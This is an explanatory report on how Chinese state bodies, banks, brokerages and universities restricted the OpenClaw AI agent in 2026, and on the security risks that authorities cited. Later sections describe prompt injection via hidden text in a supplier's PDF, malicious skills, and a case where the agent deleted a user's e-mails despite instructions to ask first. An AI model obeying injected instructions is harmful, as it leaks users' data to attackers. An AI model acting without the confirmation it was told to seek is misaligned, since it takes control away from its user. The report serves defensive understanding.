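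The NVDB's list otherwise differs from the notices. It doesn't require anyone to report existing installations to superiors, ban personal phones or mention the relatives of soldiers. The NVDB even tells "party and government bodies", along with enterprises and individuals, that they can use security tools and antivirus software for real-time protection. This sentence may be boilerplate, since it covers practically every computer user in China, but it would be strange to include if the NVDB believed that all government bodies had just received an order not to install OpenClaw.

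The dates also suggest that the notices and the NVDB's list are separate documents. Bloomberg's sources said on 11 March that the notices had gone out "in recent days", so at least some came before the list. Whoever wrote a notice could have seen a draft of the list, since the NVDB consulted many organisations, or could have worked from the earlier warnings that Reuters mentions. It is just as possible that two security offices arrived at the same rule independently, because large organisations routinely require approval for new software.

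Later public guidance was no more specific about the state's own offices. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, lists individual users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers as the intended readers of CNCERT's joint guidelines of 22 March. State-owned companies are enterprises, but the list has no category for government agencies. This would make sense if agencies were getting their instructions through internal channels.

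### How an internal instruction travels

A "notice" (*tongzhi*) is a standard official document that higher bodies in China use to tell lower ones what to do. Lower bodies can forward it with a covering note that adds their own requirements. A central ministry typically sends a notice to its provincial counterparts, which pass it to the cities, and the cities pass it to the counties. Article 7 of the State Secrets Law reflects this structure: central agencies manage or guide secrecy work in their "own system". In a state-owned group, the notice goes from the parent company to its subsidiaries, and in a bank, from head office to the branches.

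Local governments and party committees also give orders to the offices in their area, so a city bureau may receive orders on the same subject from two authorities. An employee there may get only a message in a work chat or a few sentences at a meeting, and could describe the rule accurately to a reporter without knowing which office began the process. This would explain why the sources knew a lot about the restrictions but little about who had ordered them.

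Agencies seldom publish these instructions and have little reason to. The instructions are for their own staff, and China's rules on open government information, last revised in 2019, let agencies withhold information about internal management. Publishing them also takes effort, because Article 35 of the State Secrets Law requires agencies to review the text for secrets first.

Restrictions are much tighter for a classified notice. Article 21 limits knowledge of a state secret to the smallest group that needs it for work, and under Article 18, a lower office that classifies its own follow-up document must give it the same level as the original. There is no sign that the OpenClaw notices were classified. Reuters' sources lacked permission to speak to the media, but employees commonly face that restriction even with ordinary documents.

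An internal notice also lets officials demand more of state employees than of everyone else. CNCERT and the NVDB wrote for companies and private users who could legally run OpenClaw, so they had to explain how to use it safely. A ministry writing to its own offices can tell them not to install the program, and can later relax the rule without announcing a change of policy.

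## How did banks and brokerages apply the restriction?

Banks were already limiting programs like OpenClaw on their internal networks when the notices became public, so the notices probably changed little for employees using bank computers. The notices mattered more for personal phones and machines with open internet access. Brokerages had more to change, because some of their teams were still testing OpenClaw in early March. The finance industry's association then published a warning on 15 March, which some outlets described as a ban although it only gave advice.

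### Controls on bank networks

On 11 March, the day of the Bloomberg report, several people in banking told Liao and Chen that their banks' internal networks strictly restricted access to agents such as OpenClaw. Liao and Chen did not name the banks.

A bank can keep OpenClaw off its network without a rule that mentions it. Office staff in large companies usually can't install software without an administrator's password, and a bank can also filter or cut off its internal computers' internet access. An employee who installs OpenClaw anyway can't use it if the network blocks the model provider's address, because the gateway has to send a request to the provider and get a tool call back before it can act. The employee could get round this by connecting OpenClaw to a model inside the bank, but would need the bank's permission to use one.

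Liao and Chen did not report when these restrictions began. Their article appeared the same day as news of the notices, so some of the bankers could have been describing a new instruction. The restrictions seem more likely to predate the notices, because the bankers were talking about a whole category of tools, whereas the notices, as far as anyone knows, concerned OpenClaw and related apps.

If the controls predated the notices, the notices mattered mainly where the controls had gaps. A filter on the internal network does not cover a marketing department's laptop on an ordinary internet connection, or identify who installed the program before the filter was in place. Bloomberg's sources described a ban on personal phones and a duty to report existing installations, both of which would have been new to many employees even at a bank with strict controls.

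### Alerts from supervisors

GMT Eight's commentary of 25 March says, without giving a source, that several banks received supervisory notices and some imposed their own bans. The notices may be the mild alert about updates that the same site reported in a newsflash on 12 March. If so, the commentary made a request to fix security holes sound much more like the notices that Bloomberg had reported. The source of the claim about internal bans is unclear.

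Later evidence does support the existence of alerts. On 9 October, Xindengtong's *信托业紧急“封杀”AI智能体* ("Trust Industry Urgently 'Blocks' AI Agents", 2026), a news digest for the trust industry, reported that regulators in several parts of the country had earlier issued alerts specifically about OpenClaw. The regulators warned that the program had extensive system permissions and serious vulnerabilities, collected and uploaded user data automatically, and could be controlled remotely by outsiders. They said the consequences could include mass leaks of client information, mistaken trades and loss of assets.

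The digest doesn't name these regulators or date their alerts, but their concern with clients and trades suggests they are financial supervisors. The phrase "several parts of the country" also suggests that local offices wrote separately, which would help explain why employees described different rules. The digest doesn't mention any order to remove the software.

No bank is publicly known to have confirmed its own ban on OpenClaw. According to some accounts, large state banks forbade private installation while they built their own agents. Two banks announced such agents, but the evidence for the ban still comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who did not identify the banks.

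### Brokerages

Some people at brokerages, which trade shares and other securities for clients, wanted to use OpenClaw. Industry insiders told Liao and Chen that some quantitative trading teams, which use mathematical models to choose trades, were exploring it for organising data, writing reports and automating research on strategies. Much of that work is repetitive. To test a trading rule, an analyst collects years of prices, writes code that applies the rule to them, runs it and describes the result, then repeats the process with a slightly different rule. An agent can do this overnight without access to any client's account, but it does send the firm's code, and perhaps the strategy itself, to the company that provides the model.

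By 20 March, many brokerages had issued internal compliance notices restricting OpenClaw, according to a Chinese newspaper report of that date based on conversations at several firms. The notices mainly covered installing, deploying and using it on company devices and internal networks. The restriction on use made them broader than most of the instructions Bloomberg and Reuters described, since it could also cover browser-based versions.

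Zhang Ning, quoted in the newspaper, explained why several brokerages had banned such tools outright on their internal networks. An agent retrieves data from one system, analyses it and acts in another. A malicious instruction or add-on can travel along the same path, and investigators would struggle to find where the damage began. This is a particular concern for a brokerage, which may have to show a regulator or an angry client who placed a trade and why.

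It is unclear what prompted these compliance notices. The newspaper cites CNCERT's alert of 10 March, which named finance as a vulnerable industry. The brokerages may also have been responding to the NVDB's list of 11 March, which warned of mistaken trades and hijacked accounts. Many of China's biggest brokerages are state-controlled, so they could have received the notices sent to state-owned enterprises. The dates of the brokerages' own notices are not known, so any of these explanations is possible.

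According to secondary accounts, CITIC Securities and GF Securities, two of the largest brokerages, barred OpenClaw from work computers. This is unconfirmed, because neither firm is known to have published such a rule and the newspaper report does not name any brokerages.

But the brokerages' suppliers Wind, Tonghuashun and East Money, which sell financial data and the software for viewing it, had all announced "lobster" products of their own. An agent inside a data terminal that the brokerage had already approved could reach a trading desk without anyone installing OpenClaw. A compliance notice that named only OpenClaw might not have covered it.

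### The association's alert of 15 March

The National Internet Finance Association (NIFA) published its alert on its official WeChat account on a Sunday, four days after the Bloomberg report, according to MLex's *China industry body warns of security, fraud risks from OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). Zhou's China Daily article *Industry body warns of OpenClaw risks in financial sector* (2026) called it the country's first warning about OpenClaw specifically for finance. It was probably the first public one, but regulators seem to have alerted some banks by 12 March.

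An English translation of the whole text, apparently by machine, is in GMT Eight's *China Internet Finance Association releases "Risk Warning"*. NIFA gave four reasons for concern:

- An attacker who takes control of the agent could steal banking passwords, payment keys or the credentials that let a program trade securities, and then move a customer's money.
- The agent could transfer funds or buy an investment product by mistake, and it would be hard to establish who was legally responsible.
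- Credit records and loan papers could end up in the agent's logs and with outside companies, where more people might see them, and for longer, than the original purpose required.
- Criminals could use the craze to sell fake "AI stock trading" schemes, or offer to install the program and take over the customer's computer.

NIFA's advice to financial institutions against installing OpenClaw covered only terminals that handle client information, movements of funds, risk reviews or trades. It also advised them not to enter customers' financial information, transaction data, credit approval papers or other sensitive data into the agent. It suggested that they bring OpenClaw and other agents under their existing security management and train their staff.

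NIFA told consumers to be "extremely cautious" about installing OpenClaw on devices they used for banking, trading or payments. It advised those who needed the software not to let it operate financial services, and not to enter identity numbers, account numbers or payment passwords. It also told them to keep OpenClaw updated, be strict about add-ons and monitor what they spent on the model.

#### A recommendation, with conflicting summaries

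NIFA recommended these measures but did not prohibit the software. The measures appear under a heading translated as "Prevention Suggestions", and NIFA advised institutions not to install the program on terminals. The sentence on customer data is firmer ("should not" in the translation), but NIFA set no penalty or deadline for either measure and did not ask anyone to report existing installations.

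The advice also did not rule out OpenClaw everywhere in a company. A bank's design department, for example, could have used it to lay out posters without going against the advice, if the department's computers handled no client data or transactions. Some of Bloomberg's sources described a ban on using OpenClaw on any office computer, which would have applied to the designers too.

Zhou reported the recommendation accurately, writing that NIFA "advised" institutions not to install OpenClaw on devices for core operations. Other summaries were stronger than the text:

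- An AI-generated digest beside Caixin's article had NIFA urging financial institutions to ban the tool.
- MLex wrote that NIFA had urged consumers not to install it on devices they used for financial services, though NIFA had given them instructions for doing so more safely.
- GMT Eight's commentary went furthest, with "a direct prohibition" on using "uncertified" agents in core business. The translation on GMT Eight's own site mentions neither a prohibition nor any kind of certification.

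#### The force of an association's advice

NIFA can discipline its members under its own rules but can't fine a bank or take away its licence. Its alert alone did not forbid employees from doing anything.

NIFA's alert could still have had a good deal of influence. The central bank backs NIFA, and a compliance officer would not want to explain to a supervisor why the company had ignored a public warning a month before losing customer data. The easiest course would be to copy the advice into the company's internal rules, which employees would then have to obey. Some of the brokerages' compliance notices may have started this way, though others may predate the alert.

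The alert probably mattered most to private payment companies and online lenders, which were not state-owned and so were not covered by the notices as Bloomberg and Reuters described them. The advice about terminals would have changed very little at a large state bank that already blocked agents on its network.

### The central bank's remark

Tom's Hardware reported the "proactive yet prudent" line as a central bank warning. The line comes from the central bank's technology conference on 11 March, where, according to Jiang's fuller account, officials called for the "active, prudent, safe and orderly advancement of AI applications" in finance. They also wanted banks to integrate technology more deeply into their business.

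This remark is closer to conditional encouragement than to a warning, and it is not evidence that the central bank restricted anything. The central bank does not mention OpenClaw in either account of the conference. The conference took place on the day of the Bloomberg report, which may be why readers connected the two.

### Agents that banks built themselves

Some state banks were building agents at the time of the notices. Gu Shu, the chairman of Agricultural Bank of China, said in March that the bank had launched one called ABCClaw. According to Jiang, it helps staff who deal with borrowers by processing data on environmental projects, cross-checking information and drafting the reports the bank needs before it lends.

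Postal Savings Bank of China uses its agent, PSBC-Claw, to monitor information around the clock and send risk alerts. The bank planned to extend it to administration, lending and risk management. China Daily called both products the banks' own "versions" of OpenClaw in its headline, which may overstate the connection. PSBC-Claw is adapted from JiuwenClaw, an agent built on the Chinese framework openJiuwen. Jiang does not report that either bank used OpenClaw's code.

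With PSBC-Claw, the bank, not the employee, controls which data the agent may see, which skills it may use and what it may produce. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Jiang that OpenClaw's extensive default permissions and weak security settings clearly conflicted with banks' requirements. A bank that blocked OpenClaw and launched its own agent was therefore fairly consistent, because it objected to the lack of control more than to agents themselves.

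Zheng's June 2026 article, *银行Agent如何卡在真实业务里* ("How Bank Agents Get Stuck in Real Business"), found that most AI agents at several large and medium-sized banks were confined to software development, office work or testing. A technology employee at one commercial bank said that developers could release agents freely in the test environment, but that approval went no further than office use. Staff at other banks, including state-owned ones, confirmed that very few agents took part in core business. According to GMT Eight's commentary, Wei Liang, deputy head of a government-backed telecoms research institute, had similarly recommended in March that operators of critical infrastructure limit OpenClaw to research and testing.

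Published figures can overstate adoption. One large state bank reported more than 500 "scenarios" for its language models in 2025, but a financial technology worker told Zheng that some banks count the same tool once for every department that receives it. She also said banks often chose smaller models so they could run them privately, and that many employees in trials rarely used the resulting sales-script tools because they preferred free outside products such as Doubao and DeepSeek. If that is typical, a bank that provides its own agent can't assume employees will stop wanting outside ones, and it still needs a rule about them.

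National policy after March favoured agents that banks could supervise. In May, the internet regulator and two other departments published a policy encouraging the use of agents in credit approval, transaction monitoring and account security, according to Economic Daily's *银行智能体守牢风险底线* ("Bank Agents Hold the Line on Risk", 2026). By 21 June, banking also had its first official guidance on developing and using AI safely, according to Meng and Zhou's *银行业AI加速狂奔* ("Banking's AI Races Ahead", 2026).

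### Trust companies in October

The most recent restriction in finance came from trust companies, which manage money and property for clients. Xindengtong reported on 9 October that several had just forbidden employees to upload internal documents to AI agents in general, not just OpenClaw. The reported rule covers only the documents, although the headline described it as blocking agents.

People in the industry expected companies to start reviewing open-source components, isolating agents' permissions and keeping records of their use. Seven months after the notices, at least some employees of Chinese financial companies could evidently run agents, since these measures and the rule on uploads would make little sense otherwise.

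## How were the notices enforced?

Bloomberg's sources described only one enforcement procedure, which required several organisations to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters described anyone carrying this out. Any fuller account relies on inference from how offices usually deal with unauthorised software, and on the instructions that some universities published for themselves that week.

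### From declaration to removal

The reporting may not have started with individual employees. In the text reprinted by The Star, "several of them were instructed to notify superiors", and "them" refers to the agencies and enterprises. Companies may therefore have had to report to their parent company or regulator. NTD retold this as staff reporting to their supervisors. Both probably happened, because a company can't report its installations until it has asked its employees or searched their computers. But no source described an employee making a declaration, or mentioned a form or a deadline.

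Employees had some reason not to declare a copy, since doing so meant an inspection and perhaps questions about which documents the agent had read. Someone who deleted the program beforehand no longer had a copy to declare. Neither news agency reported whether organisations promised leniency to people who came forward.

There is also no account of superiors passing the declarations on, although Chinese institutions have channels for this kind of report. Peking University's bulletin *网信工作动态* ("Cybersecurity and IT Updates", 2026) records that the university fixed eight network security risks in March, and reported seven of the fixes to the education ministry through an online platform and one to the Beijing police. The bulletin doesn't describe the risks, so they may have been unrelated to OpenClaw. A state company could have reported its OpenClaw installations in a similar way, but that is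 a guess.

Bloomberg's sources did not explain what the "security checks" involved. The checklist from UCAS gives some idea of what a technician would look at. It gives users a command that shows whether anything is listening on port 18789, the numbered channel on which OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections by default. If the address shown is 0.0.0.0, the gateway accepts connections from every network the computer is on. The checklist also warns that OpenClaw stores the keys to model accounts as plain text, so an intruder on the computer could copy them.

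An office worried about a leak would learn more from the agent's session transcripts, which can show which files the agent opened and what it did with them. The office would have to read these before deleting anything. Bloomberg's sources mentioned the check before the removal, and that order would leave time to read them.

*Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent* (Blackwell, 2026) reports a warning from Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, that OpenClaw's own uninstaller leaves remnants. Shen advised users to make a backup, clean up by hand and revoke the agent's permissions. Revoking permissions is probably the most important step, because an access token for a mail account can keep working after the program is deleted, until someone cancels the token. Uninstalling OpenClaw also cannot recall documents it has already sent to a model provider.

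By 11 March, private users were paying people to uninstall OpenClaw. That day, Guiyang Evening News ran the headline *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026) ("Some People Have Already Paid 199 Yuan to Uninstall the 'Lobster' They Paid 500 Yuan to Install"). Cao and Jiang, in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, found a Shanghai seller who charged 299 yuan and had completed more than ten removals. These sales to consumers are not evidence that state offices were removing OpenClaw. An employee who hired such a seller to remove it from an office computer would have given a stranger access to that computer.

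The phrase "possible removal" suggests that some copies could stay, and other notices allowed use with prior approval. But a security department that received a request in early March had little guidance for judging it. According to Cao and Jiang, a research institute under the industry ministry was only then starting to develop standards for "Claw" agents, covering matters such as users' control over permissions. The department could use the NVDB's list of precautions or refuse the request.

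State bodies still used other agents. According to Peking University's bulletin, national ministries and centrally owned enterprises were the first users of AgentMind, an agent system that the university's researchers launched on 17 March. Its developers promoted it as traceable and controllable, qualities a security department would look for.

### Finding undeclared copies

Self-reporting reveals only the copies that people admit to. An organisation could look for the others by searching its computers for the program, scanning its network for the gateway's port, or checking for traffic to model providers. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported that any state office did so.

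#### Installed programs

Large organisations often manage their office computers with software that can list programs and search for files. This software can find OpenClaw's folders even when the agent isn't running. Suitable tools existed a month before the notices. On 3 February, Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, directed readers to detection scripts from the security company Knostic.

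This method depends on knowing what to look for, so a search for "openclaw" could miss an old copy installed as Clawdbot or Moltbot, or a Chinese product with its own name and folders. In *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?*, Cowell (2026) argued that the Chinese clones then appearing were harder to monitor than the original.

#### The gateway's port

A security team can also scan the network for machines that respond on port 18789. Older versions of OpenClaw's gateway accepted outside connections on that port by default, according to Shanghai Jian Qiao University, which cites a count of more than 340,000 copies worldwide reachable from the internet.

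A scan of this kind misses any gateway that accepts connections only from its own computer. UCAS recommends this setting, so an employee who followed the safety advice would also have hidden the program from the scanner, probably unintentionally. Running the UCAS command on the computer itself would still find the gateway, but only if the gateway was running on the default port. The Tsinghua University Press handbook notes that the address can change with the version, the type of installation and the settings.

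#### Traffic to model providers

An office firewall usually can't read the encrypted messages between OpenClaw and a model provider, but it can often see which service they go to. OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", which sends requests to the model even when the user is doing nothing. Shanghai Jian Qiao University mentions this because it can run up a large bill. It would also help a security team identify computers to check, such as an unattended one that contacts a model provider at regular intervals all night.

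Traffic to a model provider is a reason to inspect a computer, but it does not prove that OpenClaw is installed, because other programs contact the same providers. Checking for this traffic also fails if the employee runs the model locally with a program such as Ollama, which the Tsinghua University Press handbook lists as an option.

#### Devices and servers elsewhere

None of these methods covers a laptop at home or a phone on its own mobile connection. Where such devices fell under the order that one Reuters source described, an employer would have had to rely on the employee's word or ask to inspect them.

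Cloud versions are also hard to detect. Guiyang Evening News explained that they keep working while the user's computer is off, because the agent runs on servers belonging to a company such as Tencent or Alibaba. A technician checking the office computer might find only a chat window, even if the employee had sent the agent a folder of internal documents. The office could block the cloud service's address, but blocking access would be harder if employees reached the agent through WeCom or Feishu and the office needed those messengers for its ordinary work.

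### Instructions at universities

There is no evidence that universities received the notices that Bloomberg and Reuters described. The universities' own instructions are the best available comparison, because they covered the same software in the same week and some of them are public.

Blackwell reports that over a dozen universities issued urgent notices between 9 and 12 March, and summarises five of the notices. The article, on a recruitment site for academics, should be read with some caution. It gives OpenClaw's launch date as January 2026, two months after the actual launch, and its headline calls the notices "bans" although at least one allowed the software under certain conditions. The first five rows of the table rely on Blackwell's summaries, and the other two rely on the universities' own documents.

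| University | Date | Rule on installing | Other orders or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai College of Science and Technology | 10 March | Forbidden on campus | Uninstall immediately and wipe the data; scans for violations |
| Central China Normal University | 9 March | Forbidden on office servers | Check permissions and exposure to the internet |
| Anhui Normal University | 10 March | Not to be deployed unless necessary; forbidden on campus-network devices that handle sensitive data | None reported |
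| Jiangsu Normal University | 11 March | Only in isolated virtual machines or in the cloud | No exposure to the internet |
| Wuhan University of Science and Technology | 11 March | No private installation on campus devices; approval required | Keep full logs; report emergencies; upload no sensitive data |
| Peking University | 10 March | No ban | Five security checks; no exposure to the internet |
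| Shanghai Jian Qiao University | Undated | Not recommended on a main work device | Isolate the program, update it and keep logs |

Zhuhai's order comes closest to a ban, and it is the only one of the seven that reportedly included scans for violations. It also demanded an immediate wipe, but if people deleted the agent's records along with the program, the college would have had trouble finding out what had leaked.

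State ownership does not explain how strict a university was. Zhuhai's college and Shanghai Jian Qiao University are both private, yet Jian Qiao's advice is among the mildest. In its notice, Jian Qiao explains how to run OpenClaw in a container or virtual machine, choose a trustworthy model provider and turn off automatic updates for add-ons, but does not ask anyone to declare or remove a copy.

The Wuhan notice most resembles the state notices that required prior approval, but Blackwell says in one place that any use needed approval and in another that research did. If approval was available only for research, an administrator who wanted help with paperwork may have had no way to apply.

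Central China Normal University issued its notice on 9 March, the day before CNCERT's alert and two days before the Bloomberg report, so neither can have prompted it. The university may have been responding to the industry ministry's public warning in February, or to an unpublished instruction.

Peking University warned its users about OpenClaw and then taught them to install it. On 10 March its computer centre told people already running the program to secure it. A week later, a research laboratory held a beginners' lecture on raising "a lobster of your own" and demonstrated the installation. The library ran a session on 27 March, and the university's April bulletin lists a series of salons called "Raising Lobsters by Weiming Lake", after the lake on campus. Peking University is a state institution under the education ministry, and its staff reported these classes as achievements in bulletins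 that go to the university's leaders. They are unlikely to have done so if the university had received a general order not to install OpenClaw.

The five checks in Peking University's reminder cover the same subjects as the UCAS checklist, in the same order. Either one university copied the other or both worked from a common text. Security offices in other state bodies may have borrowed from one another too, so if two of the March notices had similar wording, that wouldn't prove one authority wrote both.

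Two institutions in Hong Kong published rules that are closer to Bloomberg's account of the strictest notices. PolyU CPCE's *AI-related Security Reminder* tells staff of the college, part of Hong Kong Polytechnic University, not to install OpenClaw on college-owned computers or on any device connected to the internal network. The college still allows testing by people with enough expertise, provided they use no institutional data. CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, goes further and also covers variants of OpenClaw on campus-network machines. Hong Kong has its own regulators, so these rules are useful as examples of wording but are weak evidence about orders on the mainland.

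### Penalties and results

Bloomberg, Reuters and NTD do not report any penalties for installing OpenClaw, any results from the security checks, or how many copies were declared or removed. They also do not report any organisation lifting its restriction. Blackwell mentions Zhuhai's scans but not whether they found anything.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing happened. The two news agencies wrote within days of the notices, when many checks were unlikely to have finished, and an office that reprimands an employee over software has little reason to announce it. But there is also no public evidence that the restrictions worked.

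Counts of running OpenClaw copies can't show whether state employees complied, because they include private users, whom the notices did not cover. The Chinese total could have fallen even if every state employee had ignored the rules.

The strictest instructions can still be called a "ban" despite the lack of results, because an employer can forbid a program without checking every computer. But nobody has published the evidence needed to tell whether OpenClaw disappeared from state offices.

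## What security risks did the authorities cite, and how real are they?

Bloomberg's sources gave security as the reason for the notices but did not name a particular risk. In public advisories between February and late March 2026, several Chinese authorities warned that outsiders could take over OpenClaw, trick it into leaking data or infect it through add-ons, and that the agent could delete files by mistake. Researchers and users have run into all of these problems. There is much less evidence of actual damage in China, and no state office there is publicly known to have lost data through OpenClaw.

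### The warnings in order

MIIT published its first warning on 5 February, five weeks before the Bloomberg report. According to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026), the ministry had found through monitoring that some copies of OpenClaw had default or badly chosen settings that left them open to attacks and leaks. It advised organisations to check what they had exposed to the public internet and to tighten their login and access controls. Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* noted that the warning was not an outright ban.

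Two organizations outside China had warned about OpenClaw before the March notices. The American security company Palo Alto Networks published *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) on 29 January, and the University of Toronto issued its *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) on 4 February.

The next Chinese warning came from an account affiliated with the National Administration of State Secrets Protection. Global Times reported on 8 March that it had appeared "last week". The account urged government agencies to be extremely cautious while downloads from Chinese addresses were rising fast. It was the only published warning from these weeks aimed mainly at government agencies, and it appeared at about the same time as the notices. This strengthens the case that the secrecy administration was behind some of the notices, although the warning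 itself was not an order.

On 8 March the state news agency Xinhua posted an introduction to OpenClaw that included a risk warning. NTD's *China’s ‘Lobster’ AI Craze Draws Security Warnings as Operating Costs Rise* (2026) also mentions an MIIT warning in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, but gives no date. The MIIT warning is so similar in content to the February alert that they may be the same.

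CNCERT issued its alert on the evening of 10 March. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, translated its description of the default security settings as "extremely fragile". CNCERT listed four risks:

- Hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into revealing the computer's system keys.
- The agent could misunderstand its user and delete important e-mail.
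- Malicious plug-ins could steal passwords.
- Attackers could use flaws that were already public to take over the system.

The NVDB's "six dos and six don'ts" followed on 11 March. It begins with four settings in which people use OpenClaw and gives separate advice for each.

| Setting | Main risks | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Malicious add-ons; attacks that spread through the internal network; no record of what the agent did | Separate network; approval before use; full logs |
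| Software development and maintenance | Unauthorised commands; leaked passwords and network layouts | Virtual machine or sandbox; no administrator rights; human approval of important steps |
| Personal assistant | Deleted files; theft of keys stored as plain text | Access only to necessary folders; encrypted keys |
| Financial trading | Mistaken trades after someone tampers with the agent's memory; stolen accounts; runaway orders | Human review; an emergency stop; official components |

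The six pairs of dos and don'ts apply to everyone. According to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), users should install official updates, limit exposure to the internet, grant few permissions, use skill marketplaces safely, guard against manipulation and browser hijacking, and maintain these defences over time. Among the don'ts, the NVDB told users to avoid any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password.

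The same day, Xinhua interviewed the telecoms research official Wei Liang, who gave much the same advice. Wei added that the latest version fixes known flaws but does not remove the risk, because attackers keep changing their methods.

On 12 March the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre issued an alert for factories, published by Huanqiu. The centre warned that an agent on a control-room computer could send wrong commands, stop a production line, damage equipment or mistakenly publish confidential process data. It said companies should in principle not give OpenClaw system-level permissions and should never connect it directly to an industrial control network.

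A cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, published another alert on 13 March. According to Cui, the centre criticised OpenClaw's architecture, default settings, handling of flaws, plug-ins and control over the agent's behaviour. The Ministry of State Security published its manual on 17 March.

The 22 March guidelines from CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China were the most similar to the notices, because they advised individual users not to install OpenClaw on everyday work computers. They also advised these users not to run it as an administrator or process sensitive personal data with it. The guidelines asked cloud companies to assess the security of their services and protect the servers that run the agent.

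### Exposed gateways

UCAS warned that the gateway did not require authentication by default, so anyone who could reach an unprotected copy over a network could operate it. They could then use the agent's permissions and copy the keys to its model accounts.

Counts of exposed copies rose quickly, though they measured different things:

- In late January, over 1,800 exposed copies had leaked keys and other data, according to OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary.
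- In February, SecurityScorecard detected more than 135,000 exposed copies. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College cites this number in its risk analysis.
- Shanghai Jian Qiao University's figure of more than 340,000 comes from "public security monitoring data" that the university does not identify.
- In late March, live checks found about 500,000, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study.

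A reachable copy may still be hard to break into if it has a strong password and current updates. *ASTELD* reports that attackers could have directly exploited more than 15,000 of the 500,000 copies, or about 3%, through known flaws. It also mentions more than 30,000 copies with serious security risks. Even 15,000 computers that strangers can control is a serious problem, but the larger totals make it look worse than it is.

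These numbers are also a poor guide to state offices, because an office computer normally sits behind a firewall, where a scan from the internet would not find its gateway. But the firewall does not stop an infected computer on the same internal network from attacking the gateway, which is the kind of spread the NVDB warned about.

An attacker could sometimes also get in through the owner's web browser. *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an alert from the Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC), described a critical flaw that let malicious websites hijack the agent without any action by the user. The browser runs on the same computer as the gateway, so it can be a way past the firewall. The flaw affected versions before 29 January, and WASOC had received no reports of attacks on the state government's networks.

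### Prompt injection and the "lethal trifecta"

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it is working on as one body of text, and it cannot always distinguish commands from material to read. Instructions placed in a web page can therefore make the agent leak sensitive information, as The Hacker News (2026) explained in its report on CNCERT's alert.

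Such a leak is possible when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside, a combination the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta". The Online Citizen reported that security experts had criticised OpenClaw for combining all three.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to compare three suppliers' quotes for office chairs and e-mail a summary to her manager. One supplier has added an instruction to its PDF, in white text on a white background, to e-mail the other two quotes to that supplier. The employee can't see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the document. If the model treats it as part of the task, the agent will send the supplier its competitors' prices.

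The employee can prevent this by removing any one of the three elements:

- **Private data.** She has the agent read each quote in a separate session, with no access to the other two and no memory of them. It may still obey the hidden line, but it has no competing prices to send.
- **Untrusted content.** She types the prices into a spreadsheet herself and gives the agent only that. The hidden line never reaches the model.
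- **Outside communication.** She lets the agent save a summary on the computer but blocks it from sending anything out. It may put the competing prices in the wrong place, but the supplier never receives them.

Turning off e-mail is not enough to block outside communication, because an agent that can open web pages can leak data by including it in the address of a page it requests. Removing one element also prevents only the leak. The hidden line could instead have told the agent to delete the quotes, which requires no outside connection.

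The precautions also make the agent less useful, because the employee wanted it to read outside documents, compare them and send the result, and the attack relies on those same abilities. An ordinary office computer with an open mailbox and access to internal files already provides all three elements.

### Malicious skills

A skill can contain a program that steals the user's data, or instructions in ordinary language that lead the agent to steal it with its own tools. Antivirus software may catch the program, but the instructions look much like any other text.

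Malicious skills for OpenClaw were already circulating when MIIT gave its first warning. Researchers found more than 230 of them on GitHub and on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace, between 27 January and 1 February, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The skills were disguised as tools for cryptocurrency trading or managing social media, and users who followed their documentation installed the malware themselves. The NVDB's advice about ZIP files, scripts and passwords fits this method well.

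Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party skill, or add-on, in January and found that it sent data to an outside party and injected prompts without the user's knowledge. They blamed a lack of vetting in the skill repository. The test confirmed that a skill could do what the Chinese authorities later described, though one case doesn't show how common such skills are.

Automatic screening does not reliably catch malicious skills. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study in which simpler detection methods missed up to 89% of them. These methods looked only at a skill's meaning or searched for known malware patterns, but the danger often came from several parts working together.

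The NVDB also warned of counterfeit OpenClaw download sites with infected installers, according to *MIIT NVDB Warns Against Fake OpenClaw Download Sites and Malware-Infected Installers*, an undated article on a site about the software. An employee could therefore install malware, thinking it was OpenClaw, without opening the skill marketplace.

### Mistaken deletion

The agent can cause damage without an attacker. In the best-known case, a safety specialist at Meta's superintelligence lab tested the agent on a simulated mailbox for weeks before giving it her real one. According to Fudan University, she repeatedly told it not to act without confirmation, but it began deleting her e-mails at high speed. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

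Fudan's account suggests that a compression function was probably responsible. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent shortens the earlier part of a long conversation, and an instruction such as "ask me first" can be lost. If so, her weeks of testing gave her false confidence, because a small test mailbox may never have triggered the compression.

This case closely matches CNCERT's warning about e-mail and shows why the NVDB asked for human approval of important actions. The model may lose or ignore a request, but a separate program that blocks every deletion until the owner clicks "yes" still works when that happens. Shanghai Jian Qiao University added that small or old models make such mistakes more often, which is a drawback for an office that runs a small model on its own computers to keep its documents private.

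### Flaws in the software

The industrial security centre wrote on 12 March that OpenClaw had more than 80 disclosed flaws. The real number was probably higher, since Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College had counted at least 110 by 28 February. Attack code for three of those was publicly available.

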